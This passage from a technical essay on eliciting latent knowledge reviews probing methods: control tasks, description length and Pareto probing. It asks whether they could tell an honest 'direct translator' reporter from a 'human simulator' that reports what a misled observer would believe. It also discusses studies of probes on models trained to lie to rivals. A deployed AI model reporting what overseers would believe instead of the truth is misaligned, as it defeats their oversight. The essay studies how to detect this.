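Choosing the most selective design could even exclude the direct translator. If the predictor's concepts do not match human ones, translating them may require memorising a long list of arbitrary correspondences. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that only a design that scores 80 per cent on random labels can learn this list, while one that scores 56 per cent can learn the human simulator. If both designs score 98 per cent on human-labelled cases, their selectivities are 18 and 42, and the developers will pick the second design, which cannot learn the direct translator. Pimentel and colleagues' objection to penalising memorisation is therefore more serious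 in ELK than in linguistics.

### Labels from a misled judge

Mehrafarin and Konstas's controls suggest a better test for ELK, using labels that match what a human simulator would say and differ from the truth. Nobody appears to have published such a control for a reporter, but developers could try one as follows.

The developers would stage cases in which the footage is misleading. In half, a thief takes the diamond while faked footage shows it still in place, and in the other half the diamond is safe but the footage shows an empty pedestal. Each case gets a true label from the developers' records and a belief label from a judge who has seen only the footage. The developers would also include ordinary cases, where the two labels agree. They would then train the same reporter design once on the true labels and once on the belief labels, and compare the two reporters' accuracy on held-out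 staged cases.

The ordinary cases are necessary because a misled judge's answer to a yes-or-no question is always the opposite of the truth. With only staged cases, a reporter could learn the belief labels by reading the truth and reversing it. Adding ordinary cases means it would also have to detect misleading footage. It might manage that, so success on the belief labels would not prove that it follows the judge's reasoning. Asking where the diamond is, which has many possible answers, would make the shortcut harder.

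If the design learned the true labels well and the belief labels badly, that would be evidence that it cannot easily simulate that judge. This evidence would apply only to that judge and training method, because a design can fail to learn something its weights could express. If the design learned both sets of labels, it would have enough capacity for either reporter, and the control would not show which one ordinary training produces.

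Even a linear probe may be able to learn both what is true and what people of a past era would have believed. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, collected statements that are false today. People of a past era would have believed some of them, such as that the "luminiferous aether" carries light, and would have rejected the others. A linear probe separated the two groups with 95.2 per cent accuracy, and its direction in activation space was almost unrelated to that of a probe for truth. The result is only suggestive, because a language model wrote the two groups from different instructions, and the probe may have detected other differences between them.

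Developers could also use the two sets of labels to test a reporter after training. They would train it only on ordinary cases, then check which set its answers match on staged ones. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, ran a similar test with a game. The prompt gives a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With allies, the true bit and the prescribed answer always match, so a probe trained on those cases could be detecting either one.

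Jayabahu trained linear probes to predict the true bit in ally cases and tested them in rival cases. On a version of Gemma-2-9B that had learned to lie to every rival, the probe's AUROC was 0.006, meaning it ranked the cases almost exactly backwards, as a probe for the prescribed answer would. A probe trained on true labels from both kinds of case scored 1.000, but it had about twice as many examples and may have read a copy of the bit from the prompt.

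In another test, two probes on Llama 3.1 8B were right in every held-out ally case, but one scored 0.080 in rival cases and the other 0.986. Both were linear, the kind of probe that Hewitt and Liang found most selective for tagging. The result shows that two simple probes can agree on all the easy cases and still disagree on the rest, although the alternative to truth in this game is the model's own prescribed answer rather than a judge's belief.

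A reporter could still pass a staged test by simulating the person who staged it. Unlike true labels, belief labels remain available in hard cases, because developers can always show a human judge the footage and record the answer. If a reporter agreed with the judges in every hard case, even where the developers had reason to expect hidden tampering, the developers should suspect a human simulator. Disagreement would not prove honesty, since it could also come from error or from simulating a better-informed judge.

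## Description length

Selectivity compares a probe's accuracy on two tasks but doesn't measure how much the probe had to learn to reach that accuracy. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov measure that learning in bits and add the number of bits needed to correct the probe's errors. Their score is based on the minimum description length principle from statistics, under which the best model of some data is the one that gives the shortest description of the data, counting the description of the model itself.

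### Alice and Bob

Suppose Alice has n representations, x₁ to xₙ, and the correct label for each, y₁ to yₙ. Bob has the representations but not the labels. Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible, and the number of bits she needs is the codelength.

Without a probe, encoding one of K possible labels takes log₂ K bits, so encoding n labels takes n log₂ K bits. Voita and Titov used Hewitt and Liang's tagging data, which has 950,028 training words and 45 tags, so encoding its training labels this way would take 5.2 million bits.

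Alice can do better if she and Bob share a trained probe p. She can then send each label in −log₂ p(y|x) bits, so labels that the probe considers likely cost little:

data cost = −Σᵢ log₂ p(yᵢ|xᵢ)

Encoding a label takes one bit if the probe gives it a probability of 50 per cent, 0.014 bits at 99 per cent, and 6.6 bits at 1 per cent. The number of bits needed to encode the labels is the same log loss that researchers minimise when they train a probe.

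But Bob has no trained probe, because training one requires the labels. Alice could send him the weights, but Voita and Titov's main probe, with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, has about 2.1 million of them. At the usual 32 bits each, they would take 66 million bits, more than twelve times as many as sending the labels with no probe. Voita and Titov therefore used two codes that need fewer bits, which *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) had tested on image classifiers.

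### The variational code

In the variational code, Alice sends each weight only as precisely as the predictions require. She and Bob first agree on a prior α, a probability distribution over the weights that they choose before looking at any labels. Training then produces a second distribution, β, instead of a single value for each weight. If β is wide for some weight, that weight can vary a lot without harming the predictions. The codelength is

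L_var = KL(β‖α) − E_β[Σᵢ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ|xᵢ)]

KL(β‖α) measures how far β departs from the prior α, and is the code length of the weights θ. The other term is the code length of the data, averaged over weights drawn from β.

For example, let the prior for one weight be a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. If β is the same curve, sending the weight takes no bits, since Bob can draw it from the prior himself. If β is instead centred on 1 with a standard deviation of ⅛, sending the weight takes 3.0 bits. Training minimises the sum of the two terms, so it makes a weight precise only when the precision saves more bits on the labels than it adds for the weight. Voita and Titov chose a prior under which training tends to switch off whole units, so their method also shrinks the probe.

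### The online code

In the online code, Alice sends no weights. She and Bob agree on the probe's design, its random starting weights and the training algorithm. She sends a first block of labels without a probe, at log₂ K bits each. Both of them then train the same probe on that block, and she uses it to send the next block more cheaply. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels:

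L_online = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ p_θᵢ(labels in block i+1 | representations in block i+1)

Here t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, and θᵢ stands for the weights after training on the first i blocks.

For example, Alice might use this code to send the tags for eight words: dog, sing, cat, eat, dog, sing, cat, eat. The tags alternate between noun and verb. One representation has two values, one for nouns and one for verbs. Another has four, one for each distinct word. The probe is a table that records which tag came with each value. It assigns a recorded tag a probability of 90 per cent, so sending that tag takes 0.152 bits. For a value not yet in the table, it assigns each tag 50 per cent.

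| Labels sent | Bits, two-value representation | Bits, four-value representation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 (dog, sing) | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 and 4 (cat, eat) | 0.30 | 2.00 |
| 5 to 8 (all four words) | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Total | 2.91 | 4.61 |

The finished table gets every tag right with either representation, so accuracy cannot distinguish the two. The codelengths differ because the two-value table already covers "cat" and "eat" after the first block, while the four-value table still needs a separate entry for each.

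Voita and Titov estimate how much of the online codelength is due to the probe itself by subtracting the bits needed to encode all the labels with the finished probe. In the example, the eight labels can be encoded in 1.22 bits with either finished table. This leaves 1.70 bits for the two-value table and 3.39 for the four-value table, so the number of bits doubles with the number of entries.

### Real tags against random tags

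Voita and Titov ran both codes on ELMo's three layers, with real tags and with Hewitt and Liang's control labels. They used a probe that Hewitt and Liang had found to have low selectivity. Each cell gives the real task first and the control task second.

| Layer | Accuracy (%) | Variational codelength (kilobits) | Online codelength (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
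| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

At layer 0, accuracy is higher on the random labels than on the real ones. This layer represents each word without its context, which limits accuracy only on the real labels.

But a probe has to learn a lot to memorise a random tag for every word, and the codelength includes what it learns. The variational code is 64 per cent longer for random tags than for real ones at layer 0, and more than five times as long at layer 1. The extra bits go towards describing a larger probe. Of the 1,000 units in each of the probe's two hidden layers, training at layer 0 kept 33 and 49 for the real tags, and 214 and 137 for the random tags.

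The random labels still take far fewer than 5.2 million bits to send, because the probe has to learn each word's label only once. Blier and Ollivier prove that if every occurrence had its own label, drawn uniformly at random, almost no code could send the list in appreciably fewer than n log₂ K bits.

Voita and Titov repeated the test with ten probe designs, which had one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. At layer 0, accuracy was higher on the control task in eight of the ten designs, but the codelength was longer for the control task in all ten. At layer 1, the variational codelength for real tags stayed between 82 and 85 kilobits. The codelength for the control task's random tags varied more, from 468 to 648 kilobits, and was longest for the smallest probes, which had trouble memorising them.

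Codelength also gave steadier comparisons between layers than accuracy did. In one training run, accuracy was 97.48 per cent at layer 1 and 97.31 at layer 2. With another random seed, it was 97.38 and 97.48, which reversed the order. Over five seeds, the codelengths of the two layers remained clearly different.

Voita and Titov also replaced ELMo's weights above layer 0 with random matrices. Tagging accuracy at layer 1 fell only from 97.8 to 95.7 per cent, but the online codelength rose from 192 to 294 kilobits. Across seven language tasks, the trained model nearly always had the shorter code. The exception was coreference (deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing), where the variational code at layer 2 was slightly shorter for the random model (54.3 kilobits against 56.8). The online code at that layer was still clearly shorter for the trained model (55 against 65).

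Researchers still combine the two methods. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) uses online codelengths to study a forecasting model and counts a probe as selective if it shortens the code for the real labels but not for the control labels.

### Few examples and small probes

Researchers before Voita and Titov either gave the probe less training data or made it smaller so that its accuracy would distinguish real tasks from random ones. The online code is short when a probe learns from few examples, and the variational code is short when a few imprecise weights are enough. The two codes mostly agreed, so Voita and Titov concluded that both reflect the strength of the regularity linking representations to labels.

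The variational and online codes do not always agree. On a standard set of small photographs, Blier and Ollivier needed 89.0 kilobits with the variational code and 45.3 with the online code. For handwritten digits, they needed 22.2 and 4.1. Voita and Titov suspect that the particular variational method caused the gap. In theory the two codes converge as the data grow, but only under assumptions that neural networks usually violate.

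*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves part of the connection. Voita and Titov estimate a probe's codelength by taking the online codelength and subtracting the codelength of the data under the finished model. The paper shows that, on average, this difference is at least as large as the description length of the trained weights, so a model that learns from few examples must also have a short description. The proof relies on a condition that can fail if the model fits its labels badly or memorises them so thoroughly that the weights nearly identify them. It may therefore not cover a probe trained on a control task. A description is short in this sense if the training algorithm often produces those weights, which need not be few or small.

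### Dependence on the prior and the learner

In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel and colleagues object that the result depends on the prior, which a researcher can "hack" to favour some probes over others. In the earlier example, a weight close to 1 took 3.0 bits to describe, and a weight equally close to 0 would have taken 2.3. If Alice and Bob had instead agreed on a prior centred on 1 with a standard deviation of ⅛, the weight near 1 would have needed no bits and the weight near 0 would have needed 46, even though the probes were the same. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) makes the more general point that one model can have a short description under one code and a very long one under another.

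It is unclear how much the choice of prior matters in practice. Blier and Ollivier tried several ordinary priors and got similar codelengths. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) also calls the choice seemingly arbitrary, and addresses this by proving that asymptotically optimal codes exist for Transformers, the design behind most language models. But two such codes can still differ by a fixed number of bits on a particular model, which could decide a close comparison.

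The online code has no explicit prior over weights, but the learner's agreed design and training algorithm play the same role, because whatever they learn quickly gets a short code. In *What they do when in doubt*, Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2020) trained several kinds of network on four strings of nine letters, such as "aaaabaaaa", with the middle letter as the right answer. "Give the middle letter" and "give the fifth letter" both fit these examples, but the two rules give different answers on longer and shorter strings.

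To compare the rules, Kharitonov and Chaabouni sent the training examples followed by new strings labelled by one rule, then repeated this with the other rule. A convolutional network needed 0.00 nats for the fifth-letter rule and 202.64 for the middle-letter rule (a nat is about 1.44 bits). A Transformer needed 35.04 and 4.84 nats respectively, so which rule was simpler depended on the learner.

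Large networks are also at a disadvantage in the online code because they tend to overfit the first few blocks. One of Blier and Ollivier's image networks predicted new labels better than chance after 1,000 examples, but needed 5,000 before its total codelength fell below that of a code with no model. Blier and Ollivier reduced this early loss by switching between models as the data grew.

Which representation has the shorter code can also depend on the number of labels. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which the label is whether a hidden subset of the bits in a string contains an odd number of ones. It compares two representations, the string itself and a copy of the label that is sometimes wrong. The copy is useful at once but never becomes perfect, while the string is useless until there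 are enough examples to work out the subset, after which it gives perfect predictions. The copy therefore has the shorter code on a small dataset and the string on a large one. The paper proposes fixing a target loss in advance and counting only the bits by which the learner's loss exceeds it.

### A charge for the reporter's own work

For ELK, the variational code gives a regulariser measured in the same unit as the reporter's errors. Developers would train the reporter to minimise the code length of the data plus KL(β‖α). This would penalise a reporter that works as a lookup table, because its table needs another entry for every new scene in the training data, while a general rule stays about the same length. Developers could also use the online code to look for this fault, by training the reporter on growing shares of the human-labelled cases and seeing how soon it predicts the rest.

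Both codes charge only for what the reporter adds, so anything the predictor has already computed is free.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, use the online code to ask whether further training brings out an ability that a language model already has or teaches it a new one. They subtract the finished model's expected cost for n fresh labels from the online codelength of the n training labels:

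excess description length = L_online − n × (average loss on test data)

The result estimates how many bits of generally useful information the model learned from the labels. It is close to zero for random labels, since nothing learned from them helps on the test. It should be small when the model already has the ability and large when training has to supply it. Donoway and colleagues report that the information needed for the target task fell by a factor of ten to a hundred when they first taught models a related skill, such as multiplication.

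This looks close to what ELK needs, since the direct translator is supposed to extract information already in the predictor. A reporter that absorbed very few bits could hardly have learned from the labels how people reason about video. But a predictor trained on human behaviour may already contain a model of how people reason, and the reporter could learn to use that model from a few labels. Donoway and colleagues warn that their measure is "agnostic to the mechanism" behind better predictions and does not measure knowledge or understanding.

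### Two reporters with the same labels

Codelength is a score for a set of representations and labels under a given learner, but it does not identify the function the learner found. If the eight words in the earlier example were eight recordings from the SmartVault, and the tags were answers to "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", human labels would fit both an activation that tracks the diamond's location and one that tracks a viewer's belief. Alice would need 2.91 bits with either, so the short code is no evidence that the reporter is reading the location.

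The same holds for full-sized reporters. If the direct translator and the human simulator give every label the same probability, the labels take the same number of bits to encode with either one, however many labels there are. The total description lengths can then differ only in the bits needed to describe the reporter itself, and the translator does not necessarily need fewer.

If some labels contain human mistakes, the number of labels does matter. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, write the expected total for N labels as

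L(p) + N × (average data cost per label)

The model's description length is fixed, while the number of bits needed to encode the labels grows with the number of labels, N. Suppose the translator is 10,000 bits shorter than the simulator, both give their own answer a probability of 99 per cent, and one label in a hundred is a mistake that the simulator reproduces. The translator needs 6.63 more bits than the simulator to encode each mistaken label, or 0.066 more bits per label on average. After about 151,000 labels, the simulator has the shorter total description length.

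Marty and colleagues tested this kind of crossover on images of handwritten digits. A network could classify the digits by shape, by colour, or by a small watermark that was very reliable but took many examples to learn. Networks relied on shape when given moderate amounts of data and switched to the watermark when given more. The dataset sizes at which they switched had a correlation of 0.976 with the sizes predicted from the codelengths, although the switch was gradual. Marty and colleagues conclude that limiting the training data can sometimes keep a network on the more robust rule. In ELK, that would help only if the translator were the shorter reporter.

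Staged cases could again help show which reporter a design favours. Developers would use Kharitonov and Chaabouni's method to encode the human-labelled cases first and then the staged ones, once with true labels and once with belief labels. Whichever labels gave the shorter code would be the ones the design learns more readily. The method can detect a preference even when no trained network follows either rule perfectly, as happened with some of Kharitonov and Chaabouni's networks.

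*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) similarly compares codelengths. To measure how easily a probe can extract the intended feature of a text, its experiments use examples that all contain a misleading feature, but only some of the examples also contain the intended one. The misleading feature had a codelength of 171 and the intended feature 907 in one task, and 897 and 159 respectively in another. The corresponding test in ELK would use footage that always shows the diamond in place, even though it is really there in only some cases, so this test would also depend on staged thefts.

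KL(β‖α) is the term in the variational code that can distinguish two reporters with the same answers, and Pimentel and colleagues' objection concerns the same term. Developers who knew what a direct translator's weights look like could choose a prior that gives those weights a short code. Nobody knows this for a large predictor, and a general-purpose prior will favour whichever reporter happens to have the shorter description.

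## Accuracy against complexity

Codelength combines a probe's accuracy and complexity in a single number. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel and colleagues instead train many probes of differing complexity on one representation and plot each probe's accuracy against its complexity.

### The frontier and the area under it

A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe in the comparison is both simpler and more accurate. The Pareto frontier is the set of all such probes. Suppose complexity runs from 0 to 1, and probe A has complexity 0.2 and accuracy 60 per cent, B has 0.5 and 80 per cent, C has 0.8 and 75 per cent, and D has 0.9 and 85 per cent. A, B and D are on the frontier, but C is not, because B is both simpler and more accurate.

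The Pareto hypervolume is the area under the frontier. At each level of complexity, it counts the best accuracy of any probe at or below that level. In the example, no probe is available below 0.2, A is the best from 0.2 to 0.5, B from 0.5 to 0.9, and D from there to 1:

0.3 × 0.60 + 0.4 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.85 = 0.585

A representation gets a large hypervolume if simple probes do well on it and complex ones do better. The area is finite only if complexity has an upper limit, so the experimenter has to set one if the complexity measure doesn't have one. Pimentel and colleagues also advise against publishing the hypervolume without the curve. Two curves that cross can enclose the same area, so the hypervolume alone doesn't show which representation is better for simple probes.

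### Rank, nuclear norm and shuffled labels

Two of their complexity measures apply to linear probes, softmax(Wh), where the matrix W has a row for each label and a column for each number in the activations h. Every matrix has singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, which measure how much it scales vectors along each of a set of perpendicular directions.

The rank of W is the number of its nonzero singular values, which is roughly the number of separate directions the probe uses in the activations. To keep the rank at or below r, Pimentel and colleagues write W as a product of two smaller matrices. The first reduces the activations to r numbers, and the second predicts the label from those numbers alone.

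The nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values:

‖W‖∗ = σ₁ + σ₂ + …

A matrix with singular values 3, 1 and 0 has rank 2 and nuclear norm 4. Halving all its weights leaves the rank at 2 but lowers the norm to 2, so the norm also depends on how strongly the probe responds. Pimentel and colleagues use it as a penalty and train the probe to minimise

−Σᵢ log p(tᵢ|hᵢ) + λ‖W‖∗

where tᵢ is the correct label for the activations hᵢ. Each value of λ gives a different balance between accuracy and simplicity. They tried values from about 0.001 to 8, as well as zero. The cap on rank is a hard limit, whereas the penalty is a learning bias.

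Their other measure works for a probe of any design. They shuffle the labels in the training data, train the probe on them, and record its accuracy on the same data. Unlike in a control task, two occurrences of "run" can have different labels, so the probe has no pattern to generalise and its accuracy reflects only memorisation. In a stricter version, they also shuffle the words, which removes any sentence structure that might make memorising easier. Probes for English parsing memorised much less in that version.

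For each combination of language, task and representation, Pimentel and colleagues trained 100 linear probes and 50 networks with up to five hidden layers.

### What an unlimited probe measures

Choosing probes by accuracy alone would favor the most powerful probe, but we would learn nothing about the representation from its score, as *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel et al.) shows.

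They assume that BERT never produces the same activations for two different words or contexts. An exact coincidence is extremely unlikely, since the activations are real numbers and the possible sentences, though endless, can be listed one by one. Under this assumption, someone with unlimited computing power could recover the sentence S from BERT(S). Processing a sentence cannot add information about a label T, and neither can undoing the processing, so

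I(T;S) ≥ I(T;BERT(S)) ≥ I(T;BERT⁻¹(BERT(S))) = I(T;S)

The chain begins and ends with the same quantity, so all its terms are equal. BERT's activations therefore hold exactly as much information about any label as the sentence does. A perfect probe would measure how much information sentences contain about parts of speech, which is a property of language rather than of BERT.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved the assumption for models that read text from left to right, which include GPT-2 but not BERT. If the initial weights are random and training takes finitely many steps of gradient descent, the probability that two different prompts give the same final activations is zero. In about 5 billion comparisons between real prompts, they found no two with the same activations. They also rebuilt prompts from GPT-2's activations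 by trying candidates for each successive token until the activations matched, and recovered all 100 test prompts exactly, in 28 seconds on average. When a probe fails, they write, "it is not because the information is missing". *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) likewise identifies the difficulty as computing the answer efficiently.

The theorem also holds for untrained networks, so an unlimited probe could do just as well on a network that has learned nothing. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, found this problem even in a more demanding test. In this test, the experimenter proposes an algorithm that the network might be using and a map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. The experimenter then uses the map to give one variable the value it would have for a different input, and checks whether the network's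 output changes as the algorithm predicts.

Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, an unrestricted map can match any algorithm to any network. In one experiment, they reached 100 per cent agreement on language models with random weights. However, the map could be simpler the longer the models had trained, so its complexity distinguished trained models from untrained ones when accuracy could not.

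If the predictor's activations preserve the footage and the actions, a reporter with no limit on its capacity can recover both and compute its answers by any method, including simulating a person. High accuracy on human-labelled cases would then show only that the footage and actions are enough to determine the labels.

### What a very simple probe measures

Choosing the simplest probes leads to a different mistake, which is to favor representations that ignore context. In Pimentel and colleagues' experiments on English parts of speech, probes with a low nuclear norm were most accurate on one-hot vectors, which identify a word by a single 1 in a long list of zeros and contain nothing about the sentence around it. At higher norms, the best representation was ALBERT, a more compact relative of BERT. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, either one-hot vectors or fastText, which gives each word a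 fixed vector regardless of context, did better than BERT at every norm.

If we judged representations only by simple probes, we would have to conclude that a word's identity encodes more grammar than BERT does, which Pimentel and colleagues call nonsensical. This happens because word identity is enough for most of the task. A dictionary lookup that gives each word its most common label in the training data gets 86 per cent of English parts of speech right. A very simple probe can use little besides the word's identity, and a one-hot vector provides that in the simplest possible form.

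The one-hot vectors may also have had an unfair advantage. Pimentel and colleagues trained them together with the probe but kept the other representations fixed. The nuclear norm counts only the weights in W, so training could store facts about each word in its vector without raising the measured complexity. Developers who penalised only part of a reporter would have a similar problem, because training could move computation into the part they did not measure.

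### Usable information

Both results make sense in terms of usable information, which counts only what a given family of probes can extract. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the formal definition for a family V. Each probe f takes an input x, or no input (∅), and gives a probability for every label y. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average loss in the family:

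H_V(Y|X) = inf_{f∈V} E[−log₂ f[x](y)]

Here "inf" means the lowest value, or the limit that the losses approach if no single probe attains it. The usable information is the amount by which the input lowers this loss:

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X)

The family must allow a probe to ignore its input, which guarantees that usable information is never negative.

For example, suppose two of the predictor's activations describe the SmartVault. The first, a, is 1 if the footage shows the diamond and 0 if it doesn't. The second, b, is 1 if the footage is faked and 0 if it is genuine. A fake always shows the opposite of the truth, so the diamond is there exactly when a and b differ. If all four combinations are equally common, a and b together determine whether the diamond is there and hold one bit of ordinary information about it. But neither activation helps alone, and no weighted sum of the two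 does better than guessing, so the usable information for linear probes is zero.

Now suppose the predictor's next layer also computes the product ab. The sum a + b − 2ab is 1 when the diamond is there and 0 when it isn't, so a linear probe can read the answer, and the usable information rises to one bit. The extra layer adds no ordinary information, because a and b already determine their product.

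If V, the family of allowed probes, contains every possible function, any representation that preserves the sentence scores the same as the sentence itself. Limiting V to very simple probes gives the highest score to the representation from which the most helpful fact is easiest to extract. Raising the complexity limit enlarges V, so a Pareto curve shows how much more information becomes usable as V grows, measured in accuracy instead of bits.

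The definition leaves the choice of family open. Hewitt and colleagues treat the family as a hypothesis about how the representation encodes the property, and advise researchers to choose it for reasons outside the theory. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to balance complexity and accuracy once researchers allow nonlinear maps.

Usable information also assumes that training finds the best probe in the family, which may take more labels than anyone has. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, revise the earlier argument to allow for this. They consider a learner that starts with a prior and has seen N labelled examples, d_N, and measure how much the representation R then improves its predictions of the label T:

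I_θ(R→T|d_N) = H_θ(T|d_N) − H_θ(T|R,d_N)

Each H_θ is the learner's average loss on new cases. Under certain conditions, the result approaches the usable information as N grows. For small N it can be negative, because a learner can overfit a few examples. With very little data, learners that used BERT's activations predicted labels worse than learners that ignored the sentence and used only label frequencies.

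### A harder task

On part-of-speech tagging, even the full curves differed little between representations. Small networks did about as well as large ones, and when complexity was measured with shuffled labels, the English hypervolumes were 0.79 for BERT, 0.75 for fastText and 0.70 for one-hot vectors. Pimentel and colleagues attributed this to the task and tried dependency parsing, in which the probe must find the word that each word in the sentence depends on.

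The probe used by Pimentel and colleagues passes each word's vector through two networks, one for its role as a word that others depend on and one for its role as a dependent. It then scores every pair of words and converts the scores into probabilities. A standard parser combines information from different words before scoring them. Pimentel and colleagues removed the component that does this, so any information about context had to come from the representation. The table gives the hypervolumes, again using shuffled labels to measure complexity.

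| Language | BERT | fastText | One-hot | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Finnish | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| Basque | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Turkish | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Marathi | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.24 |

BERT's lead over fastText in English grew from 0.04 to 0.17. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that easy tasks hide much of what contextual representations contain, because a word's identity is nearly enough to solve them. They recommend probing with harder tasks.

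Marathi is the exception, possibly because it has little training data. The information-theoretic study by Pimentel and colleagues lists 203,762 training words for English and 2,997 for Marathi. With so few examples, a probe may overfit BERT's activations, as Pimentel and Cotterell's learners did.

One-hot vectors came last in every language, behind even fixed random vectors. When Pimentel and colleagues measured complexity in parsing by the nuclear norm, one-hot vectors again worked best for the simplest probes. The difference may come from the trained vectors, which the norm doesn't include. With shuffled labels, any help the vectors give in memorising the labels counts as complexity. Whatever the cause, anyone who claims that one probe is simpler than another needs to say which measure they used.

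### A curve for reporters

Pareto probing compares representations, whereas ELK developers usually have one predictor and need to choose a reporter for it. They could still train reporters over a wide range of complexity and publish the whole curve of accuracy against complexity. A single reporter's score could be high because the reporter computed the answers itself, or low because it was too simple to translate the predictor's latent knowledge.

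Developers can also compare the reporters along the curve on hard cases, without needing labels for those cases. If two reporters are equally accurate on human-labelled cases but disagree on a hard one, at least one of them is wrong about it. Developers can't tell which from the disagreement alone, but they learn that the labels aren't enough to choose between the two.

The one-hot result suggests that the simplest reporters will pick up whatever the predictor encodes most plainly. Since the predictor forecasts footage, that may well be how things look on camera. In the toy vault, a linear reporter that has only a and b can read whether the diamond appears in the footage, but not whether it is in the vault. If all the footage in the human-labelled cases is genuine, the reporter will get them all right.

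A predictor may also encode two features very unequally even when it has computed both. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that learned to classify inputs by an easy feature and a hard one, with perfect accuracy on new data for both. Yet in the layer just before the output, the easy feature accounted for over 50 per cent of the variation in the activations and the hard one for about 5 per cent.

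Suppose a model encoded the appearance of the footage and the diamond's location with the same imbalance, each along a single direction. The signal for appearance would be √(50/5), or about 3.2, times as strong. To report the location with the same confidence, a linear reporter would need weights, and therefore a nuclear norm, 3.2 times as large. A penalty on the norm would then favour the reporter that reads appearances. A limit on rank would favour neither, since each reads one direction. The imbalance can change with training, and it narrowed when experimenters trained a network on the hard feature first.

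Pimentel and colleagues' warning about easy tasks applies to questions that the footage alone can answer. A reporter that sees only the footage would be the equivalent of the dictionary lookup. If it gets 98 per cent of the answers right, the same score from a reporter that reads the predictor's activations is no evidence of further latent knowledge in the predictor. Developers should also ask questions that require more computation, such as the route a robber took between several cameras, as long as people can work out the answer with enough time.

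Linguists could move to a harder task because experts had already annotated thousands of sentences with the correct structure. In ELK, nobody can label the questions that matter most, so the vertical axis of the curve can show accuracy only on human-labelled cases. The reporters in this table are invented, and developers cannot fill in its last column.

| Reporter | Complexity | Human-labelled cases (%) | Hard cases (%) |
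|---|---|---|---|
| A. Checks whether the footage shows a diamond | 0.1 | 90 | 2 |
| B. Human simulator | 0.4 | 98 | 2 |
| C. Direct translator | 0.6 | 98 | 97 |
| D. Lookup table | 0.9 | 97 | 50 |

The frontier correctly excludes the lookup table, because B and C are both simpler and more accurate. It also shows that A is too simple to detect clumsy tampering. But B and C are equally accurate, and harder questions don't distinguish them as long as people label the questions correctly, since both reporters will still give the labelled answer.

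The hypervolume is even less helpful here. It is 0.3 × 0.90 + 0.6 × 0.98 = 0.858 with or without C, so the only honest reporter adds nothing to the score. Researchers can fill in the last column in experiments where they know the hidden truth, but developers facing a real hard case can't, and would probably choose B as the simplest of the most accurate reporters. If the translator had complexity 0.4 and the simulator 0.6, the developers would see the same curve and make the same choice, but they would get the translator.

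## Which of the two reporters is simpler

If developers choose the simplest reporter that fits the labels, they get the direct translator only if it is simpler than the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues give an argument that it is. The human simulator must contain a whole model of how people reason. The direct translator needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms, since the predictor has already worked out how the things in the room affect one another. If so, a regulariser that penalises complexity would lead training to the translator.

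Developers might widen the gap in complexity between the two reporters by training a separate reporter for each kind of question, such as where the diamonds are. A translator for that question has to define only a few concepts, whereas a simulator still needs most of the human model to answer it. Christiano and colleagues suggest weight decay or early stopping as the penalty. They leave the details open because they expect the same counterexample to defeat nearly every penalty of this kind.

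### How long the translation can get

The counterexample is a predictor with a very detailed model of the world. Suppose the question is how many people are in the room. If the predictor tracks solid bodies, the translator needs only a short definition of "person". If it tracks molecules, the definition also has to cover which arrangements of molecules make up a body, and if it tracks atoms or fields, the definition needs further layers. The human model stays the same size, so the definitions eventually take up more space than it does, even for a single question.

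Christiano and colleagues concede that this example is unrealistic and that the translation cannot grow forever, because the physical world is only finitely complex. They give a more precise version in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by three fixed rules. The predictor tracks every cell. The people in this world see only how many cells are alive in each large block, and they think in terms of objects, such as a small thing that moves diagonally. To answer a question about an object, the translator looks for the object's exact pattern of cells, while the simulator uses the people's rules about how objects move, collide and decay.

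The translator has to store the patterns, so its length grows in proportion to the number of cells in each object, while the human rules grow more slowly. At one bit per cell, an object of 100 by 100 cells takes up to 10,000 bits to specify, and one of 1,000 by 1,000 takes up to a million. "It moves diagonally" takes the same few bits for either object. The predictor can stay simple because the three rules never change, so the translator's length comes from the large difference between describing cells and describing objects.

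A long definition might still have a short description. Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor that thinks in quarks, and developers who know only that diamond is rare, hard and sparkly. The developers could specify these facts and search for the configuration of quarks that fits them. But a human simulator's answers about diamonds would fit the same facts, so the search needs a way to exclude the simulator.

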